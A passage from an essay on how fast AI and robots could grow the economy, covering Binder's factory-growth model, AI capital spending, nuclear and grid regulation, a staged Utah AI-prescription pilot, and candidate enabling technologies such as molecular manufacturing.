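He begins with a toy version. Investors build a group of automated factories in which robots make more robots and more factories. This automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at a rate *g*. The rest of the economy stays the same size and sends the sector a share *s* of its output each year. If it takes *k* dollars of buildings and equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the automated sector catches up with the old economy, and total output has doubled, after

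years = (1 ÷ *g*) × ln(1 + *g* × *k* ÷ *s*)

This follows from how the sector's capital, *K*, grows. Each year it gains *g* × *K* from reinvestment and *s* × *Y* from outside, where *Y* is the old economy's output. After *t* years, *K* has reached (*s* × *Y* ÷ *g*) × (e^(*g* × *t*) − 1), and output has doubled once *K* equals *k* × *Y*.

Americans put about 13 percent of their output into equipment, housing and other buildings, and Binder treats this share as a rough upper limit for *s*. The calculation below uses *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3.

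1. *g* × *k* ÷ *s* is 0.6 × 3 ÷ 0.13, or 13.8.
2. The natural logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7.
3. Dividing by 0.6 gives 4.5 years, which Binder rounds to about five.

If investors put in only 0.1 percent of output, the first doubling takes 12.5 years, or about twelve in Binder's version. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth adds only eight years, because after 14 months the sector adds more capital by reinvesting than it receives from outside. The growth rate, *g*, matters much more. If it were 0.3, the first doubling would take 7 years with the larger investment and 23 with the smaller one.

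### Energy takes longest

The toy version does not account for how an old economy can run short of particular things, such as machine tools. Binder's full model divides the American economy into 71 industries, and each can produce only as much as its equipment and suppliers allow. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry makes and where new equipment goes, while keeping consumption at its present level.

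The planner's final goal hardly affects what to build first. Someone who wants as many shoes as possible in ten years should spend most of that time building up steel, machinery and power, and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey it is worth taking a detour to reach a motorway.

In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States makes so little of them compared with what fast growth needs. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large, which leaves less spare production to redirect, and because power stations need a great deal of equipment. Every other industry uses energy, so Binder takes it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

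| How hard factories run | Energy output doubles | Reaches four times | Reaches eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes less than two years in either case, because by then the economy produces much more of what growth requires. Free labour would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months. The number of robots starts near zero, passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if factories run round the clock.

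Reusing existing buildings and equipment would help surprisingly little. The country has roughly $50 trillion of them, but much of that is housing, shops and offices, which a fast-growing economy would need fewer of. Binder lets his planner demolish or convert them, and finds that this saves a few months at most, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large part of their value. People are living and working in most of these buildings, and housing is poorly suited to industrial uses such as generating power. Asking people to put off buying cars and other durable goods makes almost no difference either.

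### Construction delays and saving

Those results apply if a new factory starts work as soon as the materials for it exist. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay between producing the materials and starting the factory is about half the construction time, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, because builders do not need the last materials until the end. The table shows how long the first doubling of energy output takes when factories run round the clock, for different delays and limits on how much of its output the economy reinvests.

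| Largest share of output reinvested | No delay | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70% | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

A delay costs more when everything else is fast. If an economy doubles every year, the materials in a two-year building project could have grown fourfold in the meantime. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a simple formula for this, in which *a* is the growth rate without delays and *d* is the delay in years:

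*g* = *a* × e^(−*g* × *d*)

The last part of the formula is there because the equipment that starts work today was made *d* years ago, when the economy was smaller. Solving the formula for a few cases shows what happens when factories become twice as productive.

| Delay | Growth per year with *a* at 0.8 | With *a* at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Two years | 0.38 | 0.54 |

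Growth doubles without a delay but rises by less than half with a two-year delay. Better machines would therefore bring less and less extra growth unless builders also worked faster. There is a limit to how fast some steps can go, because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip plant needs time to reduce its share of faulty chips.

Saving limits growth less than one might expect. Once an economy reinvests about 70 percent of its output, saving more makes no difference, because the industries that make machines and power equipment cannot expand any faster. Even if people consumed 80 percent of output, energy production would double in under six years, ignoring construction delays. But consumption could not rise everywhere immediately, because some industries currently have nothing left over after supplying consumers.

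How much people would save is hard to know. A standard formula for the best growth rate is (*g* − *ρ*) ÷ *η*, where *g* is the fastest possible rate, *ρ* (rho) is how much people discount each year of the future, and *η* (eta) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. A survey of more than 200 economists gave an average of 1.35 for *η*. Binder's *g*, after allowing for delays and poorer ores, is 0.59. If *ρ* is 0.02, the economy grows at a rate of 0.42 a year and doubles every 20 months. If people also feared a one-in-ten chance each year of losing their investments to war or some other catastrophe, *ρ* would be about 0.12, and the economy would double every two years.

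These rates imply that people would reinvest 60 to 70 percent of their output, compared with about a fifth in the United States now. That seems high, since they could consume more of it instead. Binder doesn't trust any model of saving in such conditions, and points out that rivalry between countries could push the saving rate up. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second within two years.

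### Planners and investors

Binder's model assumes a planner who knows in advance what every industry will need and never builds the wrong thing, so the times in his tables are the shortest possible under his assumptions. In a real economy, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would become profitable and reopen. Prices would guide much of the investment that the planner directs in the model, but with a delay, because they rise when buyers are already short of something and a new power station may take years to build. An electricity company and the factories it would supply may also wait for each other to invest, which is the coordination problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

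The planner also has mature robots from the first day. Forethought expects AI to master physical tasks later than desk work, partly because data on physical work are expensive to gather. If good robots came three years after AI that could do every office job, the whole timetable would start up to three years later. Binder says companies will probably have moved towards automation and making machinery before full automation is possible, which would have the opposite effect.

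I find it harder to say how early investors would act. A reader of Binder's first post raised the underlying worry by asking who is going to buy a car every other day.

Another reader answered that an arms race can use up any amount of production. There is also plenty of peaceful demand to meet first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

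Even so, a company cannot be sure that demand for its product will arrive on time. Suppose a plant for making robot motors costs $100 million and is equally likely to earn $240 million or $20 million over its life. Building it now brings an average profit of $30 million. If the owner waits a year to see whether demand is strong, and the delay loses $40 million of sales if it is, the average profit rises to $50 million, because the owner builds only if the plant will make money. The risk that a competitor will take the market can still make it sensible to build sooner.

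Financing costs and obsolescence matter too. A machine is worth buying if it earns more each year than

price × (interest rate + wear + expected yearly fall in price)

With interest at 5 percent, wear at 10 percent and prices falling by 2 percent a year, a $100 machine has to earn $17 a year. In a take-off, lenders would want higher interest because high returns would be available elsewhere, and newer machines would quickly make old ones less valuable. If interest rose to 20 percent and prices fell by 40 percent a year, the same machine would have to earn $70 a year. A robot that pays for itself in six weeks would easily earn enough, but a power station that takes ten years to earn back its cost would not, unless electricity became far more expensive.

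Binder's main calculations hold technology fixed, so they leave out obsolescence. They are therefore likely to underestimate how productive factories could become and overestimate how willing people would be to pay for them. Private investors might have good reason to delay investing in energy, the slowest industry in his model.

### The AI build-out

Current spending on AI shows how quickly companies can move capital when they fear falling behind. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. By the end of July, the expected total was $745 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. The four companies had spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their spending was growing at a rate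 that would double it in about 14 months.

A sum of $745 billion is about 2.4 percent of American output. If investors put that share into factories that could copy themselves, the toy formula would give a first doubling in about seven years. But data centres do not make chips, steel or power stations, so the build-out is not yet the kind of self-reproducing sector Binder describes.

The companies have also committed to spending much more in future. By late October, the commitments of those four and Oracle had passed $3 trillion by Bloomberg's count, as reported in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. About three months earlier, The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* had put the total for the four without Oracle at nearly $2.4 trillion, and Amazon's capital budget for 2026 alone at $220 billion. Alphabet's commitments grew nearly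 eightfold in a year, to more than $1 trillion.

The $3 trillion covers multiple years of spending, including $1.3 trillion of future lease payments, some of them spread over as long as 30 years. Part of the rest is for things like content licences and consumer gadgets. Still, long contracts help with the coordination problem, because a supplier with a firm order has much less reason to wait before expanding.

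Even very profitable companies are running short of cash to invest. Free cash flow, the cash a company's business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company does not expect it to be positive again until 2028. Oracle plans to ask suppliers for credit and customers for payment in advance. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Gil Luria, who summed up the shareholders' complaint as "you're investing all our money".

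The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* argues that much of big technology companies' market value depends on future AI profits, so spending less would look like a loss of confidence and hurt their share prices. This may explain why they are investing before demand is certain. It also makes their heavy investment weak evidence that the demand will come.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders held by the large cloud companies, according to *Ookla*, a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. Some of those cloud companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend part of the money on cloud services. If AI revenue is lower than expected, the losses could spread quickly. British railway investors lost heavily when share prices collapsed in the late 1840s, but the track they had paid for stayed useful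 for decades. AI chips lose their value much sooner, although the buildings and power connections would last.

Other industries have far less to invest. *The $650 Billion Bet* reports that the four companies' spending plans in February exceeded the combined plans of 21 large American companies, including Exxon Mobil, Walmart and Intel, by nearly $470 billion, which means the 21 planned to spend about $180 billion. A general industrial take-off would need similar surges in investment from makers of machine tools, transformers and power stations, few of which have profits like Alphabet's. While the AI boom lasts, they also have to compete with AI companies for loans.

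Construction still takes time despite all this money. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, counts hundreds of planned data centres that would each draw more than 300 megawatts, many of them due for completion in two or three years. By Binder's rule of thumb, that implies an average delay of 12 to 18 months. Even with a 12-month delay, the first doubling of energy output would take about six years. His faster estimates assume that builders do not have to wait for permission.

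## Regulation and political choice

Unlike Binder's imaginary planner, real builders have to wait for permits, and some never get them. Rules can delay the use of a technology, limit where and how people use it, or ban it. Each of these has a different effect on the technologies that would have followed.

### How rules affect the next technology

Suppose delivery drones would create a market for a lighter battery. Developing the battery costs $50 million, and its maker would earn $5 million from each city that allows the drones. If 20 cities allowed them, the maker would earn $100 million.

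If regulators take four years to approve the drones, the battery maker could still start work now. But investors who want a return of 20 percent a year would value $100 million received in four years at only $48 million today, which is less than the battery costs to develop. The maker will probably wait for approval, which delays the battery too.

Limits on use can do more damage than a delay. If only six cities allowed the drones, the battery would earn $30 million, too little for anyone to develop it, even though no rule mentions batteries. Cheaper research can make up for this. If AI cut the development cost to $10 million, three cities would be enough.

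A ban on drones would leave the battery with no market unless another country allowed drones or another product needed the battery.

Supersonic airliners had a small market. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde entered service three years later and could fly at full speed only over the sea. Two airlines flew 14 of them until 2003, and no successor followed. The ban was only part of the reason. Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary airliners, and Congress had stopped funding Boeing's rival design in 1971. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, but developing a new airliner takes many years.

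### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

The United States has completed very few nuclear reactors that it approved after the 1970s, and many people blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them. According to President Trump's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), the country completed 133 reactors whose construction the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those the NRC had authorised since then had entered commercial operation.

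Both reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor entered service in July 2023 and the second in April 2024, each about seven years late. The cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. The table shows how much sooner the first reactor could have started if licensing or construction had been faster.

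| Schedule for the first new Vogtle reactor | Years from application to service |
|---|---|
| What happened | 15.3 |
| Licence in 18 months, the order's new limit | 13.0 |
| Construction finished five years after the licence | 8.9 |
| Both | 6.5 |

South Korea has shown that a reactor can be built in five years. It started building two reactors at its Hanul plant in 1999 and 2000, and each entered service in less than five years. In 2020, the International Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency put the cost of a new Korean reactor at about $2,200 per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest. Vogtle cost about $16,000 per kilowatt including interest, but interest explains only part of the difference.

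Korea repeatedly built a few standard designs for a state-owned utility, so its suppliers and construction crews kept their experience. Vogtle's builders had little recent experience and started before the design was complete. Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, went bankrupt in 2017. The first plant with the same type of reactor, at Sanmen in China, also took more than nine years to build. China has a different regulator and usually builds faster, so the new design itself probably caused much of the delay.

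Korea's approach had problems too. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and several reactors had to shut down while workers replaced the parts.

Repeating a design does not always save money. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) analysed five decades of American data and found that later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first one. Indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. According to MIT News, changes in safety rules explained some of the extra cost but were just one of many causes.

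Regulation can also slow construction. If inspectors require a design change halfway through, crews may have to redo finished work while interest builds up on the loans. Trump's order therefore directs the NRC to set a high bar for demanding such changes. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that rising American costs were a policy choice, because several other countries avoided them. That may be right, but standardising designs and guaranteeing steady orders are also policy choices, so the comparison does not show that safety rules were the main cause.

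Weak demand stopped many reactors as well. Growth in American electricity use slowed sharply after 1973, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors. Utilities finished the two at Vogtle, abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never started the other ten, largely because natural gas had become cheap. Slow licensing may have contributed, since some utilities applied when gas was expensive and received their licences years after its price had fallen.

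### The licensing reforms of 2025 and 2026

The order set a limit of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on keeping old ones running. It also set a goal to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. That requires growth of about 5.5 percent a year, or a doubling every 13 years, whereas electricity generation in Binder's model first doubles in about four years.

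The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has moved quickly by its own standards. It normally completes three to six rules a year, and each takes five to seven years. According to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), it was working on 33 rules in May 2026 and had finished 5 of the 27 it planned under Executive Order 14300. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would miss the order's deadline. The NRC had also given TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades.

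One finished rule, Part 53, makes it easier to license reactors that do not use ordinary water for cooling. In Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), an NRC official predicts approval in 18 months or less and says application costs could fall by half or more. A 2023 draft NRC analysis estimated that a single applicant would save $54 million to $68 million. That is about 0.2 percent of what Vogtle cost but 5 to 7 percent of the cost of a $1 billion reactor, so cheaper licensing should help small reactors most.

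Other changes are meant to shorten the wait without lowering the standard a reactor has to meet. Legal hearings on disputed applications often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now take about a year, partly because they will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the design. Another new rule lets companies rely on evidence from an earlier government approval if the Energy Department or the military has already tested the design. An independent safety committee will also concentrate on new or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This narrower focus saves time, but the committee may miss a problem in a design that looked routine.

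The NRC has also proposed dropping a 50-year-old principle that requires plants to keep radiation doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit (ABC News, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, 2026). The principle rests on a model in which any dose, however small, adds some risk. In his order, Trump dismissed this model as unscientific, but the US National Academies supported it after a major review in 2006.

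These reforms could cut two or three years from a reactor's schedule. Faster construction would save much more time, but the NRC cannot achieve that by changing licensing rules alone.

### Power lines and grid connections

Power stations and data centres also need a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project finished in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, up from less than two years for one finished in 2008. In 2024, the utility Dominion Energy warned that some large data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, might wait up to seven years.

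Part of that wait is administrative. Developers often apply for several sites and later drop most of them, and each withdrawal can force engineers to repeat their studies for the remaining projects. In December 2025, Britain's grid operator moved projects that were ready to build ahead of the rest to address this problem. But a better queue cannot help if the area has too little power or the utility is waiting for transformers.

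New power lines can need permission from many landowners and government bodies. SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, is an extreme case. Its developers applied to cross federal land in 2008 and began construction in 2023, after arguments about its route and its effects on wildlife and Native American sites. They expected construction to take less than three years. Halving the permit time would have saved more than seven years, compared with about a year and a half from halving the construction time.

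Companies with enough money can sometimes avoid the queue. In 2024, the AI company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work, partly by running gas turbines on site. This shortcut did some harm to people living nearby. Local campaigners said the turbines polluted the air and lacked the necessary permits.

### The argument that restrictions will fail

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services provided by other people. They judge it "unlikely" that rules on training or using AI would block explosive growth, though rules might delay it.

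Their main reason is that AI able to replace most workers would be worth far more than nuclear power and could also give a country a decisive military advantage. They therefore expect governments to treat it less like nuclear power stations than like nuclear weapons, which countries have restricted only imperfectly.

Erdil and Besiroglu also expect restrictions to become harder to enforce. A government might limit how much computing power developers can use to train an AI system. They cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a system that takes all the permitted computing power to train today would take between 1/180 and 1/10,000 of it in ten years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring more and more computers.

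During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government had repealed the restrictions by the 1840s.

Binder makes a similar argument about robots. If one American state bans them, factories can move to another, and if the United States bans them, China can build a much larger industrial base. An economy that doubles every year and starts two years before its rival will have four times the rival's output. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead, and he expects that "Someone would say yes."

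This argument is strong once a country is growing that fast, but it is less clear that competition will get it there. Voters and investors might see several years of disruption before large gains. Some essential inputs, such as ASML's chip-printing machines, also come from very few places, so a few governments acting together could slow everyone else for a while.

Past economic transformations are limited evidence of whether regulation can block a technology, because a technology that governments had suppressed would never have transformed the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu say they know of no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay these transformations, but their examples would not include any suppressed technology.

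### Restrictions that have lasted

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has verifiably cloned one, even though Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. The bans have worked partly because few people want to clone a human, the risks to the child are severe, and there is little money in it. A ban on robot factories would face much stronger opposition.

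Genetically modified crops are a better comparison because they are profitable. Farmers in North and South America adopted them quickly from 1996. The European Union, a large, rich market, has restricted their cultivation for more than 25 years. It has allowed farmers to grow only a few kinds, and for most of that time just one, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain. The restriction has shrunk the market for new varieties but has not stopped the technology worldwide, and Europe still imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

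Such a rule can sometimes survive competition from neighbours. Italy closed its last nuclear plants by 1990 after a referendum and has bought electricity from France, which gets most of its power from nuclear reactors. Importing electricity made the restriction easier to keep. A country could similarly ban robot factories and buy cheap goods from abroad, though it would have to accept the loss of industrial and military power that Binder describes.

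Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. If similar limits kept full automation to a few countries, those countries could still go through a take-off.

These cases suggest that restrictions last longest when few people lose money, when imports make up for some of the loss, or when powerful countries cooperate to enforce them. A worldwide ban on a technology that could double output every year would have few of these advantages. Limits on particular uses, such as AI in courtrooms or robots in nursing homes, seem much more likely to last. Voters may reasonably prefer such limits even if they make the country poorer.

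### Organisations that change slowly

A technology can be legal and still spread slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who want to protect existing institutions from change. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want researchers to ask how to make the trials faster and when computer simulations could replace some of the tests. They accept that slowing down can give people more time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

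The essay announces a new research organisation, so it mostly states a position rather than testing it. The slow redesign of factories around electric motors supports that position. Even if AI avoided such delays by starting new companies, those companies would still need customers, licences and permission to build.

Caution about safety also slows adoption, sometimes for good reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital.

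### Rules that loosen in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that combines early use with close checking. The state allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of the trial.

1. A doctor approves every prescription before it goes to the patient. This stage covers 100 patients.
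2. The system issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. This stage covers 500 patients.
3. A doctor checks a sample every week.

The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm.

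Stages like these reveal common mistakes quickly. If the system made a serious error in 3 percent of cases, it would very probably make at least one in the first 100 patients. If it made one in every 1,000 cases, it would more likely than not make none in the first 500. Missing an error that rare may be acceptable for acne cream, but a drug that could kill someone would need a much longer trial.

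Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, asks whether the system counts as a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration before the trial began. A company could face similar questions in every state, although it could run many trials at once.

### What a delay is worth

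Whether delaying a technology for a safety review saves lives overall depends partly on how likely the review is to find a serious flaw. Suppose a new technology has a 95 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives a year and a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 300,000 people before anyone could withdraw it. If a one-year review has an even chance of finding the flaw, it would prevent 7,500 deaths on average, but the delay would lead to 9,500. If the review has an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw, it would prevent 12,000 deaths, more than the delay would cause.

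Politics can distort this comparison in either direction. Officials get blamed for accidents they fail to prevent, but rarely for the deaths of people waiting for a treatment. But companies lose money during a delay and may not pay for all the harm their products do to others.

The death toll from delaying a nuclear reactor depends on what generates the electricity instead. By one widely used set of estimates, mostly counting air pollution, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas about 3 and nuclear about 0.03. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so delaying it by two years for extra review would cause roughly 400 deaths if coal replaced it and 50 if gas did. To prevent as many deaths as the delay caused, the review would have to reduce the chance of an accident that killed 5,000 people by eight percentage points in the coal case and one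 in the gas case.

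## Breakthroughs without a general-purpose enabling technology

A technical breakthrough that removes only one obstacle does not help while others still block progress, just as faster permits do not help a builder who is still waiting for an electrical transformer. This suggests that unless some technology eases many constraints at once, each follow-on technology has to overcome its own obstacles, and the chain of follow-on technologies slows down or stops.

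Suppose a new technology faces four hurdles (research, testing, production and approval) and has a 70 percent chance of clearing each one within ten years. The table shows how likely it is to clear all four, and how likely it is that three technologies in a chain all do so.

| Situation | One technology | All three in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 24% | 1.4% |
| A breakthrough removes one hurdle for each technology | 34% | 4% |
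| An enabling technology raises the chance at every hurdle to 95% | 81% | 54% |

These figures assume that the hurdles are independent, but often they are not, because enough money or political urgency can lower several at once. The claim is therefore too strong if it means that only a general-purpose technology can make follow-on technologies arrive quickly.

### Three narrower breakthroughs

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, a nearly 200,000-fold drop. Products that mainly involve reading DNA followed quickly. Blood tests that detect Down's syndrome in a fetus went on sale in 2011, a few years after much faster sequencing machines arrived. New drugs followed far more slowly. The FDA approved about 23 a year from 2001 to 2010 and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024, and genomics was only one reason for the increase.

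The main difficulty was finding out what genes do and how to change their effects safely, which researchers had to do one disease at a time. In 2003, researchers linked a gene called PCSK9 to very high cholesterol. Others then found healthy people with a broken copy of the gene and unusually low cholesterol, which suggested that a drug could safely block the gene's effects. The first such drugs reached American patients in 2015.

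A gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease took much longer. Scientists knew exactly what was wrong with the protein behind the disease by 1957, decades before anyone sequenced a human genome. But regulators did not approve such a treatment until 2023, after CRISPR had given researchers a practical way to edit patients' genes.

Manufacturing was the hurdle for high-temperature superconductors. In 1986 two physicists at IBM, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, discovered a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any previously known material. Within a year, other researchers found one that works at about −180°C, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. People soon predicted floating trains and power lines that waste no electricity.

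But these ceramics are brittle, and they carry much less current if neighbouring crystals are even a few degrees out of line. Manufacturers took about twenty years to learn how to coat long metal tapes with well-aligned crystals. Orders from fusion companies later gave them a reason to expand. In 2021, MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a powerful fusion magnet that contained 267 kilometres of tape. Most hospital scanners still use older superconductors, which have to be kept much colder with liquid helium.

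The mRNA vaccine, which gives cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, is the fast case. The first mRNA vaccines for Covid went from design to authorisation within 2020, largely because researchers had already solved most of the technical problems. In 1990, researchers first used injected mRNA to make proteins in mice. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to stop it from provoking a strong immune reaction. A drug approved in 2018 used fatty particles similar to those in the vaccines to carry genetic material into cells.

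Governments then reduced the financial barrier by ordering vaccine doses in advance, and widespread infection made trials faster. Pfizer's main trial produced a clear result from 170 infections among about 43,000 people. If infections had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have taken roughly ten times as long to record that many.

Later mRNA products faced their own constraints. Moderna's second vaccine, against the respiratory virus RSV, was approved in the United States in May 2024, almost three and a half years after its first vaccine was authorized. The pandemic had removed several constraints at once, but mostly for one product, whereas an enabling technology would have to remove them for many.

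### What an enabling technology must do

A technology that speeds up many others has to meet three conditions.

1. It supplies research effort. Cheap sequencing identified many faulty genes, but people still had to work out how to treat each disease.
2. It supplies production. A superconductor is of little use until somebody can make kilometres of it.
3. It helps make more of itself. Otherwise its supply can grow only as fast as the industries that build it.

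The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, in *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI*, calls the third property "autogeny" and considers it the key to many technological take-offs. Machine tools have it because they can make more machine tools. His examples also include aeroplanes, which lack it, so a technology can succeed without autogeny, but the property matters most for how fast supply can grow. Hall also distinguishes a technical take-off, when people show that a technology works, from an economic one, when it changes daily life. For the Industrial Revolution, he puts Watt's engine and machine tools at the technical stage and railways and factories at the economic stage.

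The table shows scores for four candidates on each of the three conditions. A score of 0 means little help, 1 means partial help, and 2 means most of what a take-off would need. All scores are for a mature version of the technology.

| Candidate | Research effort | Production | Makes more of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI limited to thinking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI with capable robots | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Molecular manufacturing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
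| Very cheap energy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A candidate's lowest score matters more than its total, because excellent designs are of little use if nobody can build them. AI limited to thinking can plan experiments and improve its own software, but people have to run the experiments and make the chips. Its production score of 0 is slightly too low, since it could help people run existing factories better. Capable robots would fill these gaps. They could also build more robots, though advanced chips are the part they are most likely to be unable to make.

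Very cheap energy would lower the cost of aluminium, fertiliser, fresh water and new power plants, but people would still have to design new technologies. Americans spend roughly 6 percent of national income on energy, so unlimited energy would raise output by about 6 percent under the formula for making one input free, with an elasticity of 0.5. The eventual gain could be much larger as people found new uses for energy, but each use would need its own equipment and research.

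### Molecular manufacturing

Long before language models, some people expected machines that place atoms to bring about a rapid technological take-off. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny "assemblers" that would bond molecules into chosen patterns and could build copies of themselves. His more technical version in *Nanosystems* (1992) relied on factories full of molecular machinery. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* compares the idea to an extremely fast 3D printer for many products other than food.

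Drexler's design would make a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and the equipment could double itself in the same time. A one-kilogram factory could then grow to a tonne in about 28 hours, if someone could supply the materials, power and cooling. Factories built from present technology would take about a year to double.

The range of uses Drexler predicted matters as much as the speed. *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, his abstract for a conference talk, predicts that computers will need a billionth as many atoms per device, aircraft and spacecraft structures will weigh a fiftieth as much, and solar film will cost less than ten cents per square metre. If he was right, one manufacturing method would ease constraints in computing, transport, energy and medicine together.

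In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, the economist Robin Hanson shows how many separate assumptions this requires. Each scenario adds an assumption to the one before it.

1. People can place some atoms where they want them.
2. General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones.
3. Small versions in or near homes do most manufacturing.
4. These plants become so cheap that they usually sit idle, as home computers do.
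5. A plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

The first step alone might bring better sensors, computers and medical implants, but not a general take-off. The second is hard because a specialised plant usually works faster and uses less energy and material. A general plant is the better choice only if the savings from mass-producing it and from easier design and retooling outweigh these advantages. Hanson points out that general-purpose computers beat most specialised signal processors in this way. He thinks a self-copying plant would be very hard to design, but that the first group to succeed could gain a large and sudden advantage.

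Even if production were cheap, other costs would also remain. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, estimates that making a kilogram of product would take about a dollar of energy, tens of cents of raw materials and very little labour. It says that nobody can predict the costs of design, regulation and insurance, because they depend on what people want.

In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) estimates that goods made by a household machine would cost about $1 per kilogram. The machine's $4,400 price, spread over the 44,000 kilograms it makes in ten years, accounts for 10 cents of that. Taxes, licences and finance add at least 20 cents, and gas for raw material adds 70 cents.

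His figures also show why cheap energy alone has limited value. If the machine runs on acetylene, and the price of acetylene depends only on the electricity needed to make it, the total cost changes as follows.

| Price of electricity per kilowatt-hour | Cost per kilogram of goods |
|---|---|
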